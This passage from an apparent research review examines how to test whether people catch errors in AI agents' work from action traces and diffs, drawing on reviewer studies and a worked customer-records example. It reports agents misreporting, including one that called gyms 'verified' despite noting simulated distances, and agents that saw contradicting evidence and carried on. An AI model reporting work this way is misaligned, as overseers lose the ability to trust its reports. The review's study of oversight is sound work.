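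The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, were looking at old versions of their projects, and could reject a change for its style, so the 68% does not mean that they are wrong about a third of good code. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. Still, a study that took one maintainer's decision as the truth would mislabel many cases. Suppose 50 of 100 changes are right, and a maintainer rejects all the wrong ones but accepts only 68% of the right ones. The answer key would then list 66 changes as faulty, and a perfect reviewer, who flags only the 50 faulty changes, would get a hit rate of 76%.

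Adding judges helps only modestly, so it is probably better to start by asking a narrower question. If three judges each accept a correct change 68% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will accept it 76% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. Judges can check the answer to "Does the script ever join two different people?", whereas their answers to "Would you merge this?" may differ because of taste.

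Narrow questions still need checking against the request. Shen and colleagues took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework, and first labelled them with the stricter tests. They then rechecked all the labels against seven written rules and revised 11. Eight labels went from "wrong" to "correct", seven because the test required something that the problem report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and one because the test was broken. The other three went from "correct" to "wrong" because each code change failed on an input that no test covered.

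That left 55 wrong changes. For 32 of them, an AI model that Shen and colleagues used as a judge concluded that the problem report might not require what the failing test checks. Their study compared AI reviewers' performance at different effort settings. When they removed those 32 cases, neither of their hypotheses about accuracy held for any model, so the study's main findings about accuracy depended on how strictly one reads the problem reports.

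Rechecking all the labels matters because, if only disputed labels were rechecked, they could change only in the reviewers' favour, which would inflate the reviewers' scores. Some disputes will be justified, though. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that each time people rechecked the same 50 pull requests, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed. A reviewer's "false alarm" may therefore be a real fault missing from the answer key. Shen and colleagues assessed 27 apparent false alarms by mixing them with 27 rejections of changes that were wrong, so that the judges, again AI models, could not tell which were which. Human judges could assess human reviewers' complaints in the same way.

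### When the right answer is unsettled

Outside tests, people often correct an AI's work for reasons other than error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 172 occasions when software engineering students said they had stepped in. The output did not suit the task in 74% of them and was incorrect in 17%. For example, one student designing a workflow for a medical device got a response that didn't take enough account of the project. A judge who doesn't know what the student needed can't tell whether such a response was acceptable.

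People's needs can also change while they watch an agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company work with a web-browsing agent. One task was to find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetical list. Of ten completed attempts, five were wrong. Another three produced incomplete lists that differed from the researchers' answer, but the agent had reached them by a reasonable route nobody had foreseen. One participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. When participants changed a task partway through, the researchers adjusted the criteria to match.

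That was sensible in a study of how people use a tool, but in a test of judgement each reviewer would face a different question. Researchers can prevent this by using finished runs, fixing the wording of the request, and saving copies of any web pages involved. However, such a test can't show whether people notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

Some requests are unclear even when nobody has changed them. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) includes a rubric that rates a task's stated intent as complete, partial or insufficient, and lists any mismatches between that intent and the tests. Researchers can screen their cases with a similar scale. When the stated intent is incomplete, they can add the missing requirement or keep the case with "not enough information" as the right answer.

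Suppose the agent merged two records with the same name and email address but different postal addresses. They could belong to one customer who has moved, or to a father and son who share a name and an inbox. The reviewer can't tell which from the records, so the best answer is that somebody should ask the customer. If the information exists but the reviewer can't see it, as with the mail system's log, the best answer is to identify where to look.

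Reviewers should be able to answer in every case that the records are insufficient, but they should have to say what is missing so that they don't use this answer to avoid hard questions. The answer should count as wrong when the trace or the diff settles the matter. The judges who decide whether the records are sufficient should see only what reviewers will see, because a judge who has already read the mail log will find it hard to ignore.

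### Assembling the set

The following procedure puts these pieces together.

1. Draw the cases at random from all the available runs, and record how. Hand-picked cases tend to be the memorable ones. Shen and colleagues used only one change per problem report in each of their two groups, wrong and correct, and let no agent supply more than 10% of a group.

2. Write down the rules for "right", "wrong" and "not enough information" before anyone applies them. At least two judges then label each case separately, without knowing which faults are planted. For every faulty case, they should produce a demonstration, such as a customer whose orders end up in the wrong place. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) backed the verdicts in its audit of benchmark tasks with examples that the researchers had actually run, and two of them labelled a blind sample without AI help. If judges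 still disagree after discussing a case, it should leave the main set. Researchers should report how many cases they lost this way, because the remaining ones are clearer than everyday work.

3. Try the cases on a few people who resemble the intended reviewers and who will not take part later. Faults that everybody finds at once reveal little about differences between reviewers or displays. A fault that nobody finds may be worth keeping, provided that the evidence was in front of them. It also helps to ask people what made them suspicious. If they mention an oddly named column, the planting was too obvious.

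4. Prepare a faulty and a correct version of each task, and show each reviewer only one. With 12 tasks, half the reviewers could get tasks 1 to 6 in the faulty version and the rest in the correct one, while the other half get the reverse. Without this balance, a fault may look hard to find only because it sits in a hard task, and detection can vary from 8% to 75% between tasks. The even split here is for simplicity, since how often faults occur also affects how closely people look.

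5. Keep some labelled cases in reserve. A few will replace cases that fail a late check. Shen and colleagues replaced four, three of them needlessly because of a bug in their own checking software, so the checks need checking as well. The other reserve cases should stay unseen until the final test. If a team has spent months improving a review screen with the main set, good results on that set may show only that the screen suits those particular cases.

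## Testing judgement from action traces

Once researchers have labelled cases, they can test whether people can tell correct runs from faulty ones by reading the trace. Each reviewer sees the original request, the agent's final answer and the trace of a finished run. Within a time limit, they say whether the answer is right, rate their confidence and give a reason.

Reviewers should rate their confidence before giving a reason, because writing out a reason can change how sure they feel. The reason shows whether a reviewer found the fault or rejected the run on other grounds. In the customer-records case, a reviewer might reject the run because the agent merged records without a backup. That verdict would count as a hit, even though the reviewer didn't know that Ben Ruiz's record was gone. Reviewers have a time limit because with unlimited time they could redo the whole task and compare answers.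 The experiment would then measure how well they do the task themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues developed this design over three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that uses websites. Its trace consists of the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

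### What people missed in the ordinary trace

The researchers first watched people supervise the agent live on three tasks at once. One was the tuna recipe search described earlier. Another was putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, which went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant had also asked for side dishes. The trace recorded three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the trace itself was wrong, the participant could have caught the error only by checking the cart.

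The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

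Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. Some noticed a warning sign but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A better display might help people who overlook a problem, but it would do less for those who notice one and choose not to check. This study can't provide a hit rate for either group, because participants could change the task and the plan as they went.

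### Three condensed displays

For the next study, the researchers used finished runs and tried three ways of condensing the trace. A *flowchart* showed the main actions as boxes connected by arrows. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A *specification* display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For the aquarium question, one assumption would be that the family wants no guest tickets. The full trace was always available next to the display.

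Participants answered "yes", "no" or "insufficient information" when asked whether the result was correct. The counts in this table are inferred from the percentages the paper reports.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
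| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer. The 65% therefore comes from two questions about gyms, and the 39% from one about family hikes and one about dog genome files. The results don't show how much of the ranking is due to the displays and how much to the questions.

The scoring also differed between displays. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for some questions, including both wrong answers in the citation display but only one of the two in each of the others. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification display than with the others. They opened the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the additional hits may have come from the extra reading. The best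 and worst displays were only six answers apart, in a study of 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the previous one.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that people who had experience with agents, knew they were looking for errors and had access to the full trace still accepted many wrong answers. Their stated reasons suggest how this happened.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

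Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. Others pointed to the presence of evidence, including one who said the display contained the information they would have relied on themselves.

A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer if most wrong runs have one too. Suppose half of all runs are wrong, and the process looks sensible in 90% of the correct runs and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a sensible process should then raise their estimate that the answer is correct from 50% to only 53%. They may become more confident than this because recognising a familiar sequence of steps can feel like checking the work.

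An outline of the process helps when the agent left out a step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child, as the question required. An outline is much less useful when the agent took the right step but did it badly. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent opened the right website but didn't scroll to the appetizers section. The outline would include "Search the recipe site" whether or not the agent had scrolled. An outline of the customer-records run would have the same weakness, because the order of the steps is plausible and the fault is in an assumption behind one of them.

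The displays could also repeat the agent's mistakes. The researchers made the displays by hand, as a stand-in for software-generated ones, and followed the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display marked that requirement with a tick. This was realistic, since software that condenses a trace may copy false claims from it.

Researchers could directly test how the process affects reviewers' judgement by varying it separately from the result. Some runs would have a complete outline and a wrong answer, and others would skip a check but reach the right answer by luck. Reviewers who judge mainly by the process would accept the wrong answers and reject the lucky ones. For the lucky runs, researchers would have to ask whether the *result* is correct, because a reviewer could reasonably object to how the agent got there.

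### An interface that raised confidence

The last of the three studies fixed the problem of unmatched questions. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with a version of the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. In each set of four, half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of questions and interfaces across participants, so that they tested both interfaces on the same questions. Participants had about five minutes per question, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

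The new interface added a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had found evidence against it. Clicking an item took the reader to the highlighted passage or screenshot that supported it.

Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48 verdicts correct) and 77% with the new interface (37 of 48). The counts of each kind of verdict, inferred from the published averages, show that people caught no more errors with the new interface.

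| Verdict | Ordinary trace: number | Ordinary trace: average confidence | New interface: number | New interface: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

The hit rate was 13 out of 24 (54%) with both interfaces, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People did find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

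The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one. A colleague could have used that difference to decide which approvals to check again. With the new interface the difference disappeared, because confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by more than a point. The green ticks may have contributed, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, but the study changed many features at once, so it can't isolate the ticks' effect.

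With 12 people, the estimates are rough. The interval around the accuracy effect includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study hasn't shown that the interface is useless for finding errors. The rise in misplaced confidence is large by the usual convention, but its interval begins barely above zero. The 54% applies to four particular wrong answers from an agent that ran on GPT-5, and newer agents may make fewer or different errors. Participants could use the web freely and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a real difference. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, which suggests that ordinary reviewers would do worse.

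### Whether the trace contains the evidence

A reviewer may miss an error because they overlooked the evidence or because the trace contained none. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating AI agents. In most runs, the agents were answering questions like those in the Magentic-UI studies. For each run, the researchers recorded where the error entered, when it became visible in the final output, and whether anything in between contradicted it.

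In 68 runs (72%), a message or tool result contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway.

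The errors usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and became visible a median of two thirds of the run's length later. A reviewer who reads back only a few steps from the end would therefore often miss where the error began.

These findings suggest that many reviewers could find more than they do, but the 72% is not an estimate of what people would catch. The annotator was a language model, Claude, which knew that each run had failed, and knowing this makes contradictions easier to recognise. The researchers have not yet compared its records with human ones. Claude also judged that human review could reach the error in only 33% of runs, and that an independent judge who reads the unused evidence could do so in 74%. Both figures are opinions formed from the traces, since nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place.

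Reviewers may still be able to catch errors in some of the other 28% of runs. In about a quarter of all runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up. A careful reader can notice that a claim has no support even if nothing contradicts it. For each test case, researchers should record whether the trace contradicts the agent's claim, merely fails to support it, or shows no sign of a problem. If reviewers miss only the cases that show no sign of a problem, a better display of the same trace will not help them.

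The contradiction in the customer-records trace appears late, in the merge log's line about Ben and Ana Ruiz. Someone reviewing the finished run could see that line, but someone approving each action in advance could not. Wang and colleagues' sample provides little evidence about such errors, because in 92 of the runs no agent changed any shared or outside system.

### How well experts locate the error

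Asking reviewers where a run went wrong gives more information than asking for a yes or no, provided there is a dependable answer to compare with. The usual target is the *decisive error*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. If there are several, they take the earliest.

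Three experts located these errors in the 184 failed runs of their collection, Who&When, which supplied most of the runs for Wang and colleagues. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. Marking every error takes longer. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 to 40 minutes for a first pass through a trace, and nearly two hours with four rounds of checking. Participants in the Magentic-UI study had five minutes to reach a verdict. A test that also requires locating the error needs shorter traces or much more time.

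Several newer projects measured how often independent annotators chose the same step, using kappa or similar statistics that correct for chance agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 for three annotators before they discussed their answers. Agreement was 0.73 in both *CodeTracer* (2026) and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), and 0.78 in *TrajAudit* (2026). These figures are respectable, but the annotators had advantages that a reviewer at work lacks. The *CodeTracer* annotators, for instance, had a reference solution and could run the code.

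Some published agreement figures are less comparable than they look. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.67 for its longer, more code-heavy runs, but only after dropping every run on which no two of the three annotators agreed. *TRAIL* presents its agreement as high because checkers changed only about 5% of the entries, but they were correcting existing labels, and people tend to leave an answer alone when they can see it. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that the *TRAIL* annotators marked related errors in inconsistent places, and that some of their explanations contradicted the passages they had marked.

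People agree somewhat more easily on whether a run succeeded than on where the error occurred, at least when they have a clear standard. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators used a written list of requirements to judge whether an agent had fully completed its task. They agreed in 89% to 99% of runs, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. These kappas are modestly higher than those for locating the error, and the projects used different runs.

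#### Agreement on a step does not make it the cause

Experts can disagree for good reasons about which steps contributed to an agent's failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure and explain what the agent should have done instead. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agent should have searched the web first and mark its decision to write code as the mistake, while another might find that decision reasonable and mark an error in the code. The researchers kept these differences and ranked each step by the share of experts who marked it.

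Experts can also agree that a run failed at a step that barely changed its chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs. They let the agent continue several times from each point and counted how often it succeeded. A sharp fall in the success rate between two steps shows where the run went wrong.

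The researchers compared the results with labels from one person with a software background, who had read 30 failed and ten successful runs without knowing which were which. The reader reported a mistake in 23 of the failed runs and one of the successful ones. These figures resemble a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, though a successful run can also contain a real mistake that the agent later corrected. Of the 23 steps the reader marked, 18 came after the largest fall in the agent's chances of success. The researchers measured the success rate directly before and after ten of the marked steps, and it had not fallen at five of them.

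Those labels may still be correct, because how far the success rate falls at a step depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent given the customer-records task assumes in nine attempts out of ten that every customer has their own email address. Its chance of success is then only 10% before it makes the assumption, and can fall by no more than ten points when it does. The assumption is still the error that a reviewer should find. *TrajAudit* used a check that is better suited to identifying such errors. It modified 30 failed runs at the step that annotators had marked and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded. A correction at that step was therefore enough, though a correction elsewhere might have worked too.

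Who&When tests whether people or models can identify the agent responsible for a failed run, so the right answer is missing from the options when the cause was not an agent. Wang and colleagues found that 25 of the 58 Who&When runs by one hand-built team of agents ended with a final answer that no agent had written. A content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced an answer. For 21 of these runs, the Who&When labels name an agent other than the coordinator.

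A question about where an error occurred should therefore accept any step the judges consider defensible. It should also accept a correct description of the error that names no step. In the customer-records run, a reviewer could point to the comment in which the agent assumes separate email addresses or to the edit that puts this assumption into the rule. Pointing to the merge should receive less credit because the merge only applied the faulty rule. The options should also include the request, the tools and the surrounding software.

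### VibeTrace and the value of a clearer picture

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes *VibeTrace*, a tool for inspecting coding agents that displays a trace as a branching diagram. It groups actions by subtask, uses larger symbols for actions that took longer, and marks failed actions in red. Hovering over an action shows its details. Users can also go back to an earlier action and start a new branch with different instructions.

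The researchers tested the display on 20 people who had used coding agents. Each person answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Everyone saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as ordinary text logs, and the researchers swapped the formats for half of the participants. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and their average time was 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the logs.

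This is stronger evidence for a display than the comparison of the flowchart, citation and specification displays, because the same questions appeared in both formats. It seems to contradict that comparison, in which the flowchart did worst, but participants had different tasks in the two studies. Someone explaining an error in a short excerpt knows the error is there, and a red symbol may lead straight to it, whereas someone judging whether a whole run produced the right answer doesn't know whether there is an error. The customer-records run would show no red symbols, because every command in it succeeds.

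The VibeTrace experiment therefore measured whether people could reconstruct a run and locate its errors, but not whether they could judge if its result was right. It also didn't record confidence, so it can't show whether a clear diagram makes people overconfident, as the checklist in the Magentic-UI study may have done. Researchers could test this by showing people complete runs in both formats, half of them correct and half with silent faults, and asking them to judge whether each result is right and rate their confidence before any question mentions an error.

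## Testing judgement from diffs

A diff leaves out the agent's steps, so a reviewer who has only the diff can't mistake a sensible process for a correct result. But the reviewer also has less information, and must infer from the changed lines what the program did before, what it does now, and which other code the change affects.

### What a reviewer has to infer

In the customer-records case, the change that matters is the single line that drops names from the matching rule.

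To judge this change, a reviewer has to notice everything the old line did. The agent replaced it because its name comparison failed to match Jon Park with John Park. That comparison also kept relatives who share an address from being matched with each other, although the programmer who wrote it may never have thought of them. The change removes this useful side effect, and nothing in the diff mentions it.

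The reviewer also has to look in a different file to work out the new behaviour. Some customers may have no email address, and the result depends on how the database stores a missing address. If it stores empty text, the new rule treats all of these customers as one person. If it stores Python's special value `None`, the program stops with an error, because `.lower()` works only on text.

The agent may have changed the behaviour of code it never edited. If the company's sign-up page uses `same_customer` to stop people from opening a second account, Ben Ruiz can no longer register with the family's address. The diff doesn't include the sign-up page, because no lines on that page changed, so a reviewer would have to search the project for other uses of `same_customer`.

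In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own work queues. The reviewers typically gathered context first, then read the code, tested it and dealt with the discussion around it. To evaluate a change, they compared it with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. A person who doesn't know the system has no such expectation to compare the change with. This may be why understanding the change emerged more clearly than any other challenge of code review in Bacchelli and Bird's interviews with Microsoft developers, as reported in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025).

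A test of judgement from diffs also measures how well reviewers know the project. Researchers can recruit people who already work on the project, teach it to newcomers beforehand, or use code that no participant knows. Most experiments have used unfamiliar code, which treats participants equally but denies them the project knowledge that reviewers usually have at work.

### How often reviewers find planted faults

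In the 1980s, before reviewing diffs was routine, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had programmers search whole programs for faults the researchers already knew about, either by reading the code or by testing it. Other researchers later repeated the experiment. Results from that period are a poor guide to how people review diffs. *Not One to Rule Them All* points out that the early findings on reading techniques come from people who read one version of the code rather than a change. Reviews were also more formal then, and the reviewers met to discuss the code.

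Four newer experiments are closer to current practice. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, about two thirds of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files. One file contained a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. In another, a missing `break` statement doubled the shipping cost for orders to the UK.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a code change to a system for managing employees' vacations. Eighty of them got a version that pasted a user's input straight into a database command, which let an attacker insert their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number from the user without checking that it was within limits, and a negative number gave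 the user an unfair benefit. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a feature for registering users. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The table includes only the 33 people who received no hint that the review was about security.

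The smallest of the four experiments, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* by di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), had 12 developers and 16 graduate students look for three defects in a simple arcade game. The participants had first added three features to the game, so they knew its code.

| Experiment | Size of the change | Fault | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Five files of 44 to 63 lines | Forgotten discount level | 49% (52 of 106) |
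| | | Missing `break` | 47% (50 of 106) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 137 or 145 lines | SQL injection | 65% (52 of 80) |
| | | Unchecked number | 21% (14 of 66) |
| | | Ordinary bug | 52% (76 of 146) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 160 lines | Password in the log | 3% (1 of 33) |
| | | MD5 | 21% (7 of 33) |
| di Biase and colleagues | About 100 lines in seven files | Three defects | 44% (37 of 84) |

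(In the last row, each of the 28 reviewers had three defects to find, which makes 84 chances.)

Reviewers worked at their own pace in all four experiments. In the one with the game, the review took about 14 minutes on average.

The average of these figures, a little under half, depends mostly on which faults the researchers chose, so it doesn't show what share of all faults reviewers find. In the 2021 experiment, 45% of the participants found the security flaw in their version. If the researchers had given the SQL injection to only 20 people and the unchecked number to the other 126, about 27% of equally good reviewers would have found the flaw in theirs.

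The participants also differ from reviewers at work in ways that may bias the rates in opposite directions. Most people who opened the online experiments never finished. Fregnan and colleagues analysed data from 106 of 372 visitors, and the 2022 security experiment used data from 150 of 522. Those who stayed were probably more patient than most, and they had a short, self-contained change to read. But nearly all of them were reviewing code from a system they had never seen, for a small donation to charity, and nobody would suffer if they missed something.

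These rates are also hard to use as hit rates. Every participant received faulty code, so the experiments can't provide a false-alarm rate, and they used a stricter standard than a yes-or-no verdict. Fregnan and colleagues, for instance, counted a bug as found only if the reviewer left a comment near it that clearly described the problem, so rejecting the change for another reason didn't count.

### Security flaws that passed real reviews

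In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied past code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. They collected 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. The table shows some of the largest categories.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
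|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous operations | 109 | 13 |
| Input that the program doesn't check properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may access what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines and to miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. The customer-records fault is of the second kind, because the line itself is tidy and does what the agent intended.

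The researchers collected the caught and missed flaws separately, so the counts can't be combined to conclude that reviewers caught 58% of security flaws (516 of 890). They found the caught flaws by searching review comments for security terms, and the missed ones by tracing flaws from the project's bug tracker back to the changes that introduced them. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The search may also have exaggerated some of the differences between categories, because its terms included the names of several dangerous functions, such as `strcpy`, which made it especially likely to find comments about those functions.

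The categories are also broad. Both flaws in the 2021 experiment were failures to check input, but the share of reviewers who found the SQL injection was three times the share who found the unchecked number. Many who found the injection said it was a common flaw and easy to notice. A test set may therefore be more useful if it records whether a fault matches a well-known pattern and how much code a reviewer has to read to recognise it, rather than only its official category.

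### Instructions and checklists

Telling people what to look for had the largest effect in these experiments. In the 2022 experiment, a second group of 41 people received the same code, but were also told that the researchers were interested in security issues and given a definition of a software vulnerability. In this group, 46% found the password in the log and 61% noticed MD5, compared with 3% and 21% of those without these instructions.

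Braz and colleagues write that the security instructions, with or without a checklist, made people "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. For the two planted flaws together, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for a few sentences of instruction. The researchers scored only those two flaws, so the results can't show whether the instructions also led people to report flaws that weren't there.

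The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used security guide, and the other had seven, all relevant to this change. In each group, 46% found the password in the log, while 57% of those with the long list and 68% of those with the short one noticed MD5. Neither list made a statistically significant difference compared with the instruction alone. Older studies of formal inspections had mixed results on whether checklists help.

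The participants' explanations suggest why the lists added so little. Some said an item made them look again. But a question about encryption doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is safe, and one participant judged it a good choice during the review. Others read the list only after finishing, or ignored it. A checklist for agent-made changes would have the same limit. A reviewer would probably answer yes to "Is the matching rule correct?", but "Could this rule match two different people?" might prompt them to think of families.

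A warning is also not enough for people who don't recognise the fault. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it on the second look, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number.

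A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact instructions. People told to look for errors may find far more than they would in an ordinary review. Researchers can measure both rates by randomly assigning participants to one instruction or the other, as the 2022 experiment did.

### File order, size and unrelated edits

Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically. To test whether the order matters, Fregnan and colleagues put one of the two faulty files first and the other last, and reversed the positions for about half of the participants. The forgotten discount level was found by 61% of reviewers (34 of 56) when its file came first and by 36% (18 of 50) when it came last. For the missing `break`, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the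 last for 6.1. Most did not think the position had affected their result.

The paper reports the effect on the discount bug as 64% lower odds of detection. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites this as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, and omits that the other bug showed no clear effect. Its own study of 330,343 changes from 182 projects compares a file's position in the list with whether a later bug fix involved that file, which happened to 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is crude because, if more than half of all files turn up in a later bug fix, many of those fixes may have nothing to do with what the reviewer could have seen.

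File order in a test can make a fault look harder to find than it is. If the faulty file always comes last alphabetically, the hit rate will reflect position as well as difficulty. Researchers can rename files, as Fregnan and colleagues did, or vary the order between reviewers.

The experimental evidence on the size of a change is more limited. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment that found evidence of worse reviews for larger and more complex changes. People with more working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind during a task, were also better at finding defects spread over several places. The sign-up page that calls `same_customer` would be an example, since the reviewer has to remember the new rule while reading a different file.

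From records of real reviews, Rahman and colleagues estimate that each additional file in a change lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file change had a 30% chance of a comment, a similar file in a 12-file change would have a chance of about 15%. Fewer comments need not mean more missed faults, because files with more comments were no less likely to appear in later bug fixes. Such fixes were least likely for files in medium-sized changes of around ten files, rather than in the smallest changes. Paul and colleagues found that Chromium OS reviews were less likely to catch a security flaw when a change spread over more directories, and the number of directories was the strongest predictor in their model. Neither team assigned the size of changes at random, and large changes differ from small ones in many other respects.

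A large change may also combine unrelated edits. Di Biase and colleagues gave half of their participants a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code as one change, and gave the other half the same edits as two separate changes. The group with the combined change found 20 defects and the group with separate changes found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with the combined change made six mistaken complaints, while the other group made only one. For example, one reviewer of the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

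With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. The difference in mistaken complaints is statistically significant, though it is based on seven comments that one researcher classified. It still matters for agents, which sometimes tidy code nobody asked them to change. The correct and faulty cases in a test set should therefore contain similar amounts of unrelated editing.

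### What carries over to agent-made changes

In these studies, people wrote the code under review, or researchers prepared it to look human-written. The effects of instructions and file order probably carry over to agent-made changes, because they arise from how reviewers direct their attention. The detection rates are much less likely to carry over.

One reason is that the planted errors were either small slips in otherwise sound code or security flaws that an expert could recognise from the code alone. Agents make such errors too, but they also misread the task or make false assumptions about the data. For example, nobody can tell from the line `a.email.lower() == b.email.lower()` whether the company's customers share email addresses.

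Reviewers also often talk to the author. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe understanding a change as partly a matter of interacting with the author and other colleagues. A programmer may remember that she considered shared addresses and ruled them out after checking the database. An agent in a new session has no such memory, though it can read the stored trace and write a new explanation from it. Familiarity with the author may also help. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a security flaw if they and the author had a longer history of reviewing together. People can get to know an agent's habits too, but that knowledge may go out of date when the company behind the agent replaces the model.

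Volume is a third difference. The controlled experiments gave each person one review task of modest size, so they can't show how well somebody reviews the tenth agent-made change of the day, or a 3,000-line change that the agent wrote in a few minutes.

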